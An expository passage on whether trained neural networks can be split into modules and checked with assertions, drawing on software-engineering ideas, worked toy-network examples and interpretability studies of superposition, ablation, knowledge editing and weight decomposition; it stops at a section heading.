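# Splitting neural networks into modules and writing assertions about their neurons

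## What modules and assertions would mean in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers adjusted by a training procedure, often millions or billions of them, rather than on instructions that people wrote. Programmers keep large conventional programs manageable by dividing them into modules, parts that one person can understand and change without reading the rest. They also write assertions, conditions on a program's internal values that the computer can check while the program runs. Researchers in software engineering and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement) have tried to apply both practices to trained networks. Their work overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the insides of a trained network produce its outputs.

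*On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2020) illustrates the appeal of modules with a network that recognises every handwritten digit well except 5. If the recogniser were source code, a programmer would replace the part that handles 5 with the corresponding part of a better program. With a network, the developer replaces the training examples of 5, perhaps changes the network's structure, and retrains the whole network, which may make it worse at recognising the other nine digits. The same problem arises in building a recogniser for base-twelve numbers from one network for 0–9 and another for the letters A–J, because the developer needs only two of the letters and has no obvious way to extract the part that recognises them.

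### Modules, interfaces and contracts in ordinary software

A module is a part of a program with one job. Its interface is whatever the other parts may rely on: the names of its functions, the inputs they take and the results they return. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) lists the benefits people expected from dividing programs into modules. Separate groups could write separate modules with little communication, an engineer could change one module drastically without changing the others, and a newcomer could study the system one module at a time.

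Parnas showed that these benefits depend on how the programmer divides the program. His example is a program that takes lines of text, generates every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The obvious division follows the order of processing, with one module each for input, shifting, alphabetising and output, plus a small one to run the others. But all of these modules depend on the same stored characters, packed four to a unit of memory, so a programmer who changes the packing has to change every module. In Parnas's alternative, a separate module handles storage and the others access characters only by calling its functions, so a programmer can change the packing by changing only that module. Under this principle, which he called information hiding, each module hides one design decision from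 the others.

An interface in this sense is mostly a list of names and types. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, added obligations to it. One of his examples is a routine (a named piece of program that other pieces can call) that attaches a new node to a tree, a data structure in which a node can have any number of children below it. Translated into the style of the language Python, it looks like this:

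```
def put_child(current, new):
    assert new is not None                        # precondition
    old_count = current.child_count
    ...                                           # insert new under current
    assert new.parent is current                  # postcondition
    assert current.child_count == old_count + 1   # postcondition
```

The first `assert` is the precondition. The caller has to make sure that `new` is an actual node and not an empty reference. The last two lines are the postcondition. The routine has to make sure that the new node has `current` as its parent and that `current` has exactly one more child than before. The precondition and postcondition together make up the contract, and Meyer calls all such conditions assertions. To him, a failed assertion is always a bug, never a special case that the programmer foresaw. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the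 caller. If the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the bug is in `put_child`.

Given this contract, an engineer can rewrite the insertion step, for example by storing the children in an array instead of a linked list, without changing any caller, as long as the contract still holds. She can reuse the routine in another program that meets the precondition, or test it alone on a few nodes. To show that a larger piece of code is correct, she can reason from the two postconditions and ignore how the insertion works.

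Assertions can appear anywhere in a routine, not only at its start and end, and their most common use turned out to be finding errors rather than proving programs correct. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls his surprise at seeing developers use them this way when he joined Microsoft. The developers placed assertions throughout their code and ran them during overnight tests, so that a fault showed up close to where it arose. Before delivery, they removed the assertions that took more computation to check. Hoare had once treated proof and testing as opposed, but he came to think that they support each other.

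### A network small enough to compute by hand

The tiny network in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias (zero throughout this example), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" otherwise. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and each layer passes its activations to the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

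The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- First layer: N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- Second layer: N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12) and N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)
- Outputs: y1 = N21 − N22 and y2 = N22 − N21

For the input (1, −1), the first layer gives N11 = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2 and N12 = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The second layer gives N21 = ReLU(0.5·2 − 0.2·0) = 1 and N22 = ReLU(−0.5·2 + 0.1·0) = ReLU(−1) = 0. The outputs are y1 = 1 and y2 = −1.

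This network is a classifier that sorts inputs into class 1 and class 2. Its prediction is the class with the higher output score. Output scores that haven't been converted into probabilities are called logits. For the input (1, −1), the logits are 1 and −1, so the prediction is class 1.

| Input (x1, x2) | N11, N12 | N21, N22 | y1, y2 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1 |
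| (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 0, 0.2 | −0.2, 0.2 | 2 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.7, 1.3 | 0.09, 0 | 0.09, −0.09 | 1 |

On the input (1, −1), neurons N11 and N21 are on and the other two are off, and on (1, 1) the pattern is reversed. Gopinath and colleagues compare such patterns to the paths through an ordinary program, where each `if` selects a branch. They also adapt contracts to networks. The precondition is a condition on the inputs or on which neurons are on and off, and the postcondition is a statement such as "class 1 has the highest score". They derive several such rules for this small network.

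The predicted class changes somewhere between (1, −1) and (1, 1). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter the predicted class. In the example network, both scores are exactly zero on a range of inputs, including (1, 0.5), so we need a convention to choose the class there. If ties go to class 1, the boundary consists of two rays from the origin, one through (3, 2) and one through (−1, 1), and the network predicts class 2 above them.

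To find out what a part of a network does, researchers often use ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing which behaviour disappears. If N12 is fixed at zero, every neuron is off on the input (1, 1) and both scores are zero, so class 2 no longer wins. Class 2 cannot win on any other input either, because N22 now depends only on N11, through a negative weight, and cannot turn on. But N12 also affects class 1, so "the class 2 neuron" would be a misleading label. It is on for (1, 0.3), which belongs to class 1, and there it lowers N21 from 0.35 to 0.09. Even in this four-neuron network, one neuron affects both classes. Pan and Rajan call this condition tangled concerns, borrowing from software engineering.

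### Why layers and attention heads are not yet modules

Layers are the most obvious divisions in a network. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out that it remains unclear whether such structural boundaries match units of meaning. Parnas's work gives a reason to doubt that they do. Layers are steps in the processing, like his input, shifting and alphabetising modules, and nothing hides the format in which one layer passes its results to the next. If someone doubles both weights that lead into N11, they must also halve the two weights that lead out of it to keep the outputs the same. In a large network where every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, that dependence involves thousands of weights at a time.

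Parnas also noted that the two versions of his text program could have been identical once assembled into machine code. They differed in the source code, where the modules helped the programmers who worked on it. This point matters more for networks than it did for his program, because a trained network has no source code of this kind. It has only the running form, so someone has to recover any modules it contains from the weights and activations.

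Attention heads in language models are a finer division that looks more promising, but a single head can have several functions. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses attention layers to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights for computing how much every earlier token should count. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that heads do not each have one job, much as neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. It also cites work suggesting that some representations stretch over several layers. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weights inside individual heads into separate directions and reports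 several distinct functions within a single head.

One job can also be spread over many heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-layer language model in which ablating a single component of the attention weights, one that extends across the heads of a layer, sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. One head in that layer places about 60% of its attention on the immediately preceding token. A researcher looking for modules would probably have labelled it the previous-token head, but it also attends to earlier punctuation and line breaks. This is not very surprising, because designers fix the number of heads before training starts, and ordinary training rewards good outputs regardless of how the work is divided among the heads.

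### What each question takes for granted

A module in a neural network is a set of neurons or weights that performs one function and that an engineer can run, remove or replace separately. Being a layer or an attention head is not enough. Decomposition means dividing an already trained network into modules, and it assumes that the network has separable parts. A network's learned logic for one kind of output is the computation by which it gets from an input to that output. The logic is localised if a small, identifiable part of the network carries it out, and distributed if many shared parts do. If the logic for the digit 5 used the same weights in the same way as the logic for the digit 6, an engineer could not remove one without damaging the other.

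*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that two functions can involve all the same neurons and still occupy separate subspaces, which are separate sets of directions in the space of a layer's activations. The example network does something similar with its inputs. N11 depends on the difference x1 − x2 and N12 on the sum x1 + x2. Both use both inputs, but the difference can change while the sum stays fixed. Someone who examined x1 and x2 one at a time would miss this, and an engineer who divided a network neuron by neuron could miss a module in the same way.

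An assertion about a network is a condition on internal values that should hold whenever the network behaves as intended. It doesn't require modules, because one can state a condition on a layer of an undivided network, but the values must keep the same meaning from one input to the next. In `put_child`, `child_count` is the number of children because a programmer made it so, but nobody assigned a meaning to N12. Gopinath and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of intent in the design of networks, which learn from examples and often have no written requirements. Researchers therefore have to infer the condition from the finished network, which weakens Meyer's rule that a failed assertion is always a bug. The failure may be a bug, or the input may simply differ from those that suggested the condition. Hoare's warning that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification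 also applies. A proof that a certain pattern of neurons always leads to class 1 doesn't show that class 1 is the right answer.

Modules need something like assertions. To replace the module that recognises 5, an engineer has to know what the rest of the network relies on it to do. Without assertions that state this, she can only swap the module and see what happens.

In practice "see what happens" usually means measuring test accuracy, the share of labelled examples held out of training that the network classifies correctly. Lee and colleagues object that a test set samples the possible inputs only sparsely, and that two models with similar accuracy can have quite different decision boundaries. In the example network, deleting a single weight, the −0.5 from N11 to N22, doesn't change the classes of (1, −1) and (1, 1), so a test set of those two inputs would show perfect agreement with the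 original. But the right-hand ray of the boundary now passes through (4, 1) instead of (3, 2), and every input between the old and new rays has changed class. For example, the scores for (1, 0.3) change from 0.09 and −0.09 to −0.04 and 0.04.

Accuracy is an even weaker guide to what single neurons mean. If N11 and N12 are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives the same output on every possible input, so its accuracy is the same on any test set. But when N11 is on and N12 is off, the original network predicts class 1 and the swapped one predicts class 2.

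## Whether learned logic is localised or distributed

Researchers who call a network modular may mean that each neuron serves one function, that one function can be disrupted without harming the others, or that a function has an identifiable place in the weights, where an engineer could remove or replace it. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. Two functions can be disrupted separately even if every neuron takes part in both, and erasing a function from the activations while the network runs doesn't show which weights compute it.

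### Superposition

Neurons are often not specialised, partly because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons (superposition). A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge in an image or the language of a sentence, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations.

A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose it has to represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are spaced evenly around a circle. A later ReLU neuron measures a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products. If only A is present, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into zero. The later neurons therefore measure every feature correctly as long as only one is present.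 If A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the measurements of both fall to 0.5. The layer can represent a third feature, but with some interference, and a label such as "the B neuron" would be wrong for either neuron.

Whole computations can share neurons in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a construction that fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 neurons, provided at most one circuit is active at a time.

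Saha and colleagues distinguish superposition from distributed coding, in which one feature involves many neurons. A rotation can spread two independent functions over every neuron in a layer, but someone who knows the rotation can undo it. No change of coordinates can undo superposition, because three features in a two-dimensional space, for example, can't each have their own axis.

### Selective activity and causal importance

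Researchers usually look for specialised neurons by measuring selectivity, which is whether a neuron responds more to one function than to another. For networks trained on several tasks, one measure is the fractional task variance. This is the difference between the variance of a neuron's activation across trials of task A and its variance across trials of task B, divided by the sum of the two variances. A value of 1 means that the neuron's activation varies only during task A, and −1 means that it varies only during task B.

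A selective neuron may still be unnecessary. Other neurons may carry the same information, or a later part of the network may not use its output or may cancel its effect. Saha and colleagues found an example in ten recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activations back in at each step. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal determined which of the two it had to report. For each kind of evidence, the researchers found the single direction in the activations that predicted it best. These directions accounted for 77% of the variance in the motion evidence and 76% in the colour evidence. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the networks didn't depend on either direction alone.

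### Double dissociation and how to score it

Ablation directly tests whether a function depends on part of a network, but one ablation isn't enough to show that the function is localised there. If removing part A harms arithmetic but not spelling, arithmetic may just be the harder task, which damage anywhere would affect first. Neuropsychologists who study brain injuries therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms only one function and damage to part B harms only the other.

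Saha and colleagues turn this into a number, the double dissociation index (DDI):

```
DDI = max(0, min(s1, s2) − max(c1, c2))
```

Here s1 and s2 are the drops in accuracy that the two ablations cause on their target tasks, and c1 and c2 are the drops they cause on the other task. The score is zero unless the smaller of s1 and s2 exceeds the larger of c1 and c2.

In the motion and colour networks, the researchers ablated a subspace of several dimensions for each function. Average accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks before ablation. Removing the motion subspace reduced it to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour, while removing the colour subspace reduced it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The target drops are therefore 0.364 and 0.314 and the collateral drops 0.036 and 0.026, which gives a DDI of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This score is higher than it looks because the maximum here is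 about 0.37, since a network guessing between two answers is still right half the time.

### Searching for the subspaces

To find such subspaces, Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that re-expresses a layer's activations h as new coordinates z = Qh. The coordinates fall into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. To ablate A in a recurrent network, they apply Q at every time step, set the block for A to zero and use the inverse of Q to convert the result back into ordinary activations. They run the search under three sets of rules:

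- Permutation. Q may only reorder the neurons, so the search succeeds only if the two functions depend on different neurons. This is unit-level modularity.
- Rotation. Q may mix neurons but has to preserve lengths and angles, so the search can find subspaces at right angles to each other. This is orthogonal modularity.
- Bounded invertible map. Q may also stretch and skew the space, so it can separate subspaces that meet at other angles, such as the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). This is linear modularity. The bound applies to the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest.

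The tests are nested, because a rotation can achieve any separation that a permutation can, and an invertible map can achieve any separation that a rotation can. The strictest test that succeeds indicates how the network arranges the two functions.

For recurrent networks, the training objective is task sufficiency, which means that a linear readout must produce the right answers for task A from the block for A alone, and another must do the same for B. Training adjusts Q and the readouts together to reduce the sum of the two errors, plus a term that keeps Q within its family. A permutation can't be adjusted gradually, so the researchers train a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one, then round it to the nearest permutation. The objective doesn't penalise traces of task A in the block for B, so the researchers have to ablate the blocks in the running network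 to find out whether they are separate.

The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience, with accuracy above 95% on each. It compared Anti, in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with DM1, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. The two tasks share no computational requirements. Some networks used the softplus activation function, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU. Others used tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1.

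| Method of separation | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation from training | within 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons were strongly selective for one of the two tasks, and ablating the right neurons was enough to disrupt one task and spare the other. In the tanh networks, only 30% were strongly selective, and ablating those neurons damaged both tasks. A 2019 study of these tasks by Yang and colleagues used the same kind of selectivity analysis and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. However, a different ablation can disrupt Anti and largely spare DM1 in the tanh networks, which contradicts that conclusion but not the observation that most of their neurons are not specialised.

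### Whether the learned map creates the separation

A matrix with 256 rows and columns has over 65,000 adjustable numbers, and Saha and colleagues tested whether this flexibility could let training separate almost any two tasks. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average DDI of 0.261. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps with the same set of stretch factors but different orientations, and these averaged 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, so flexibility alone did not produce a double dissociation.

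The search also failed on tasks that overlap. For DM1 and a version of it with a delay between the stimuli, the best result over all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits the researchers tried was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For DM1 and a version that adds a context cue, the best results were 0.048 and 0.002, respectively.

The same table of best results lists 0.704 for Anti and 0.472 for DM1, which match the scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for invertible maps. So 0.47 appears to come from the most favourable settings. The researchers also saved a version of each map every 100 rounds of training and kept the one that did best on a stand-in for the DDI, the sum of the two target drops. This stand-in leaves out collateral damage, which may be why the invertible map scored slightly below the rotation in softplus networks, even though every rotation is an invertible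 map. The final scores come from separate trials, so they could not be high simply because the researchers selected maps that did well by chance on the test data.

The random-map control covers the motion and colour networks but not the tanh networks that produced the 0.47. Together, the controls make it likely that the separation of Anti and DM1 is real and that 0.47 is a best case rather than a typical value.

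### Retrieval tests in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate under subspace ablation. Their experiments on those models don't support the word "ablation", because the main text and appendix report what information each subspace contains but not how the model behaves without that subspace.

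Training pairs each image with one that has the same content in a different style and another that has the same style but different content. The objective pulls an image towards its same-content counterpart in one block of coordinates and towards its same-style counterpart in the other, and pushes unrelated images apart. The researchers then take a new image, find its nearest neighbours in each block and count how many match it.

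With an invertible map on Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style subspace had the right style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation, where 1 means no separation. For content, the ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0 respectively. Language models showed a similar pattern. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, permutations did not separate syntax from semantics when only the closest match counted, while invertible maps separated them strongly. The main exception was ResNets, an older family of image networks, where every kind of map gave weak results for style.

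Shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios back to about 1, so the distinction wasn't an artefact of the map. But retrieval depends on distances, and some of the invertible maps had condition numbers around 10,000. Such a map can turn a slight difference in the activations into a large distance, while the later layers still receive the original activations. A subspace that retrieves images well could therefore matter little to the model's predictions. Saha and colleagues did not test this, but they propose removing the content subspace and measuring whether the model loses object recognition but keeps its judgement of texture.

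### Masks and clusters in the weights

Replacing a module means replacing its weights, so an engineer needs separable weights as well as separable activations. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for functions in the weights. They trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They trained the mask on examples of only one function and penalised it for keeping weights, so the surviving weights were a small set sufficient for that function. The final mask could not rescale weights, because rescaling might have created a function that the network didn't have. They then inverted the mask to test how the network performed without the selected weights.

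One task was to add two pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of each sum, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the weights selected for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1%, which is chance, on the second. Deleting those weights left accuracy at 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second, a double dissociation at the level of weights. In a network without recurrence, accuracy after deletion was 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second, so the separation was less clean.

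The networks had learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights, where a programmer would have written one routine and called it twice. When Csordás and colleagues instead trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. They concluded that overlap depends more on where the data enters and leaves than on whether the computation is the same. They suggest this is because an ordinary network has no separate mechanism for sending data to a routine, and the weights that would do the sending also change the data's format. Such duplication makes maintenance harder, because repairing one copy of addition leaves the other unchanged.

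They found a similar lack of general rules in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. They trained the networks on all the commands, then trained masks on a set where "jump" appeared only on its own. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the move JUMP. The network evidently used extra weights for particular combinations, although "twice" works the same way with every verb.

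Filan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons using only the weights, without considering what function any group performs. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), they treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the strengths of the links. An algorithm then divided the graph into groups, usually 12, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. The n-cut score adds up the share of each group's link strength that leads out of the group, so a low score means clear clusters. In the 2021 work, they also scored 50 random networks as a baseline, made by shuffling the weights within each layer.

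Csordás and colleagues accept the 2020 results as evidence that some modular structure appears in standard networks, but they object that clusters of strongly linked neurons need not correspond to functions. In their view, neurons mainly carry information, and two functions can use the same neuron through different weights. Masks avoid this problem because researchers specify the function in advance, but this also means that researchers can find only the functions they think to test.

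### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

If a language model stored a fact in one part, that part should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located facts with causal tracing. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the continuation of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few adjacent layers at a time, and record how much of the original probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

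The experiment used ROME, a method that edits a fact by rewriting one weight matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. Across 652 facts, edits at layer 6 were not more successful when the tracing effect there was stronger (the correlation was −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

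Tracing predicted little about ROME's success within a layer, partly because ROME's success rate was too high to vary much. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They tested only two models, on short factual prompts.

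Their interpretation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Similarly, a programmer can change what a program prints by overwriting a variable just before the print statement, but this doesn't show where the program computed the original value. The result therefore shows only that a successful edit is poor evidence of where facts are stored, not that facts are distributed.

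Later work supports that reading. Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location, and report in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that such edits at random locations can be as effective as adjusting the whole model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, edits worked best in the layers where tracing effects were strongest, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effects had faded, and the correlation was 0.33. Even the 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because they compared facts within a layer rather than layers with one another.

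### Sparse features and pieces of weight matrices

Superposition gives researchers a reason to replace neurons with better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and a transcoder does something similar for the step from a layer's input to its output. Both have helped make activations readable, but neither yields a fixed list of parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that features can split, so that one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The substitution also reduces accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with 16 million sparse features reduced the model's performance to the level it had reached after 10% of its training.

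Another approach is to divide the weight matrices, since training acts on weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that expresses each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction of the incoming activations and writes one direction of output. The second layer of the four-neuron network from the previous section can be divided into two such pieces. The first multiplies N11 by 0.5 for N21 and by −0.5 for N22. The second multiplies N12 by −0.2 for N21 and by 0.1 for N22. N12 is zero on the input (1, −1), so deleting the second piece changes nothing there, but both pieces matter on (1, 0.3), where N12 is on. In larger networks, the pieces need not correspond to individual neurons, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

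Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version to their four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An auxiliary network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training then requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is fully or partly deleted, and it searches for the most damaging combinations. Only deleting all of them together would be too lenient a test, because two pieces that cancel each other out can be removed together harmlessly even when removing just one would do damage.

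The result is good evidence for localisation within the weights. The model needed an average of 205 of the nearly 10,000 pieces in use for each token, or about 2%, and many of the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text. The other 98% still contribute to its predictions, because using only the needed pieces raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training.

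Deletions did more harm when they were chosen to be damaging. The new predictions' divergence from the original ones was 0.83 after a 20-step search for the worst combination and over 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable. They also saw signs that some pieces take part in two unrelated computations, the same problem that neurons have.

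When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective, though the decomposition held up better when the test differed from the training. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the two approaches by training sparse features and weight pieces together. The pieces have to reproduce each weight matrix's effect on the activations as well as suit the final output. The paper reports that this produces better decompositions of deeper and larger models.

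### Large language models

The best evidence for localisation in large models concerns single neurons, which is surprising after the results on tanh networks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. Then they compared the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons for every pair of tasks.

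Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers got more decisive results from ablations, in which they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the altered problems and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points if both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points otherwise. Ablating neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on the remaining domains. Replacing the activations with averages or zeros gave similar results.

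Shared vocabulary could explain some of this pattern, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. But GPT-2, an older model that represents such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another while the model runs and while it learns.

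These figures are still compatible with the view that learned logic is mostly distributed. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered performance on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, so most of the ability survived. The study shows that certain neurons are necessary, but not that they could do arithmetic on their own, as a module would have to. It also compares four domains that are far apart, while *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) studies a single domain, comparing the effects of damaging language models with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. The damage isolated circuits for distinct language functions, but the resulting patterns of impairment were densely entangled. In the motion and colour networks of Saha and colleagues, removing the residual, which belonged to neither function, reduced accuracy on both tasks from about 87% to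 72%.

These findings are compatible if separability depends on how much two functions have in common. In the experiments so far, arithmetic and grammar separate at the level of neurons, Anti and DM1 separate in tanh networks only after a change of coordinates, and DM1 and its delayed version hardly separate. The classes of an image classifier probably lie in between. Csordás and colleagues trained masks for networks that sort photographs into ten classes, leaving one class out each time. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply while accuracy on the others barely changed, so each class had some weights of its own. But without the weights exclusive to airplanes, the networks classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Stand-alone recognisers for airplanes, birds and ships would all need the weights that detect such backgrounds.

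## Cutting a trained network into modules

Pan and Rajan, whose 2020 paper began this line of work, split a trained classifier with n classes into n modules without further training. Each module takes the same input as the original network but outputs only whether the input belongs to its own class. A classifier of airplanes, birds and ships, for example, becomes three modules, and the method copies the weights that all three need into each one.

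### From one classifier to n modules

The method relies on ReLU neurons. A neuron that is off for some input passes nothing on, so an engineer can delete it without changing the network's output for that input. To build the module for the digit 0, the procedure starts from a complete copy of the network and changes it in three steps:

1. Find the neurons for 0. The procedure runs the network on up to 1,000 training images of 0 and deletes the connections of any hidden neuron that is off, even for a single image. The neurons that survive are on for every image of 0. Deletion stops early if no more than 10% of the final layer's weights are left.
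2. Restore what the module needs to reject other digits. After the first step, the copy outputs 0 whatever the input. Pan and Rajan compare it to a program that has lost an `if` and one of its branches, so that the other branch always runs. The procedure therefore runs the network on images of the other nine digits and restores the incoming weights of every hidden neuron that is on for any of them.
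3. Reduce the output to "0" or "not 0". The weights leading to the output for 0 stay as they are, and the average of the weights leading to the other nine outputs becomes the weight for "not 0". Before this, the procedure merges neurons in the last hidden layer that lead only to the other nine.

The second step is the hardest to get right. When Pan and Rajan ran the other digits first and the zeros afterwards, processing the zeros deleted most of what the module needed to reject other digits. Average accuracy after recombination was 22.93%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The best version restores a weight in the final layer only if the original network gives the corresponding output a probability above 50%. Average accuracy fell by 0.29 percentage points with this threshold, compared with 44.15 points with a threshold of 0.01%.

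Pan and Rajan recombine the modules by running all of them on the same input. If exactly one module accepts the input, that module's class is the prediction. If several or none do, the prediction is the class whose module gives the highest probability.

### A three-class example

An example network has four hidden neurons, H1 to H4, and three classes, A, B and C. Inputs of class A turn on H1 and H2, inputs of class B turn on H2 and H3, and inputs of class C turn on H3 and H4. For simplicity, every neuron that is on has the value 1. The last column of the table gives the average of the weights for B and C, which the module for A uses as its weight for "not A".

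| Neuron | Weight to A | Weight to B | Weight to C | Weight to "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| H3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| H4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

On an input of class A, the network gives A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 0. The scores are 1, 3 and 1 on an input of class B, and 0, 2 and 3 on an input of class C. The network therefore classifies all three inputs correctly.

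The first step for class A keeps H1 and H2. On an input of class B, H2 is on, and the scores are 1 for "A" and 0.5 for "not A", so the module wrongly accepts the input. Running one example of class B restores H3, which raises the score for "not A" to 2. The module now rejects B and C and still accepts A. It contains three of the four neurons, although only H1 is exclusive to class A. If the procedure also runs an example of class C, as Pan and Rajan's would, it also restores H4, and the module contains the whole network.

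The same thing happens to the modules for B and C, and the recombined modules still work. On an input of class C, the module for B compares its score of 2 with the average of 0 and 3, which is 1.5, and accepts the input. The module for C compares 3 with 1 and also accepts the input. The gap is larger for C, so C gets the higher probability and the final prediction is correct.

A module from which the procedure has deleted nothing compares its own class's score, y, with the average of the other n − 1 scores. The gap is (n·y − S)/(n − 1), where S is the sum of all the scores. S is the same in every such module, so the largest gap always belongs to the class with the highest score in the original network. A set of n undivided copies therefore reproduces the original predictions exactly. This means accuracy after recombination would be high whether the method had isolated each class perfectly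 or isolated nothing. A formal comparison of decision boundaries, such as Lee and colleagues propose, would not detect undivided copies either, because they leave the boundaries unchanged. So it also matters how much of the network each module keeps.

### How much of the network the modules keep

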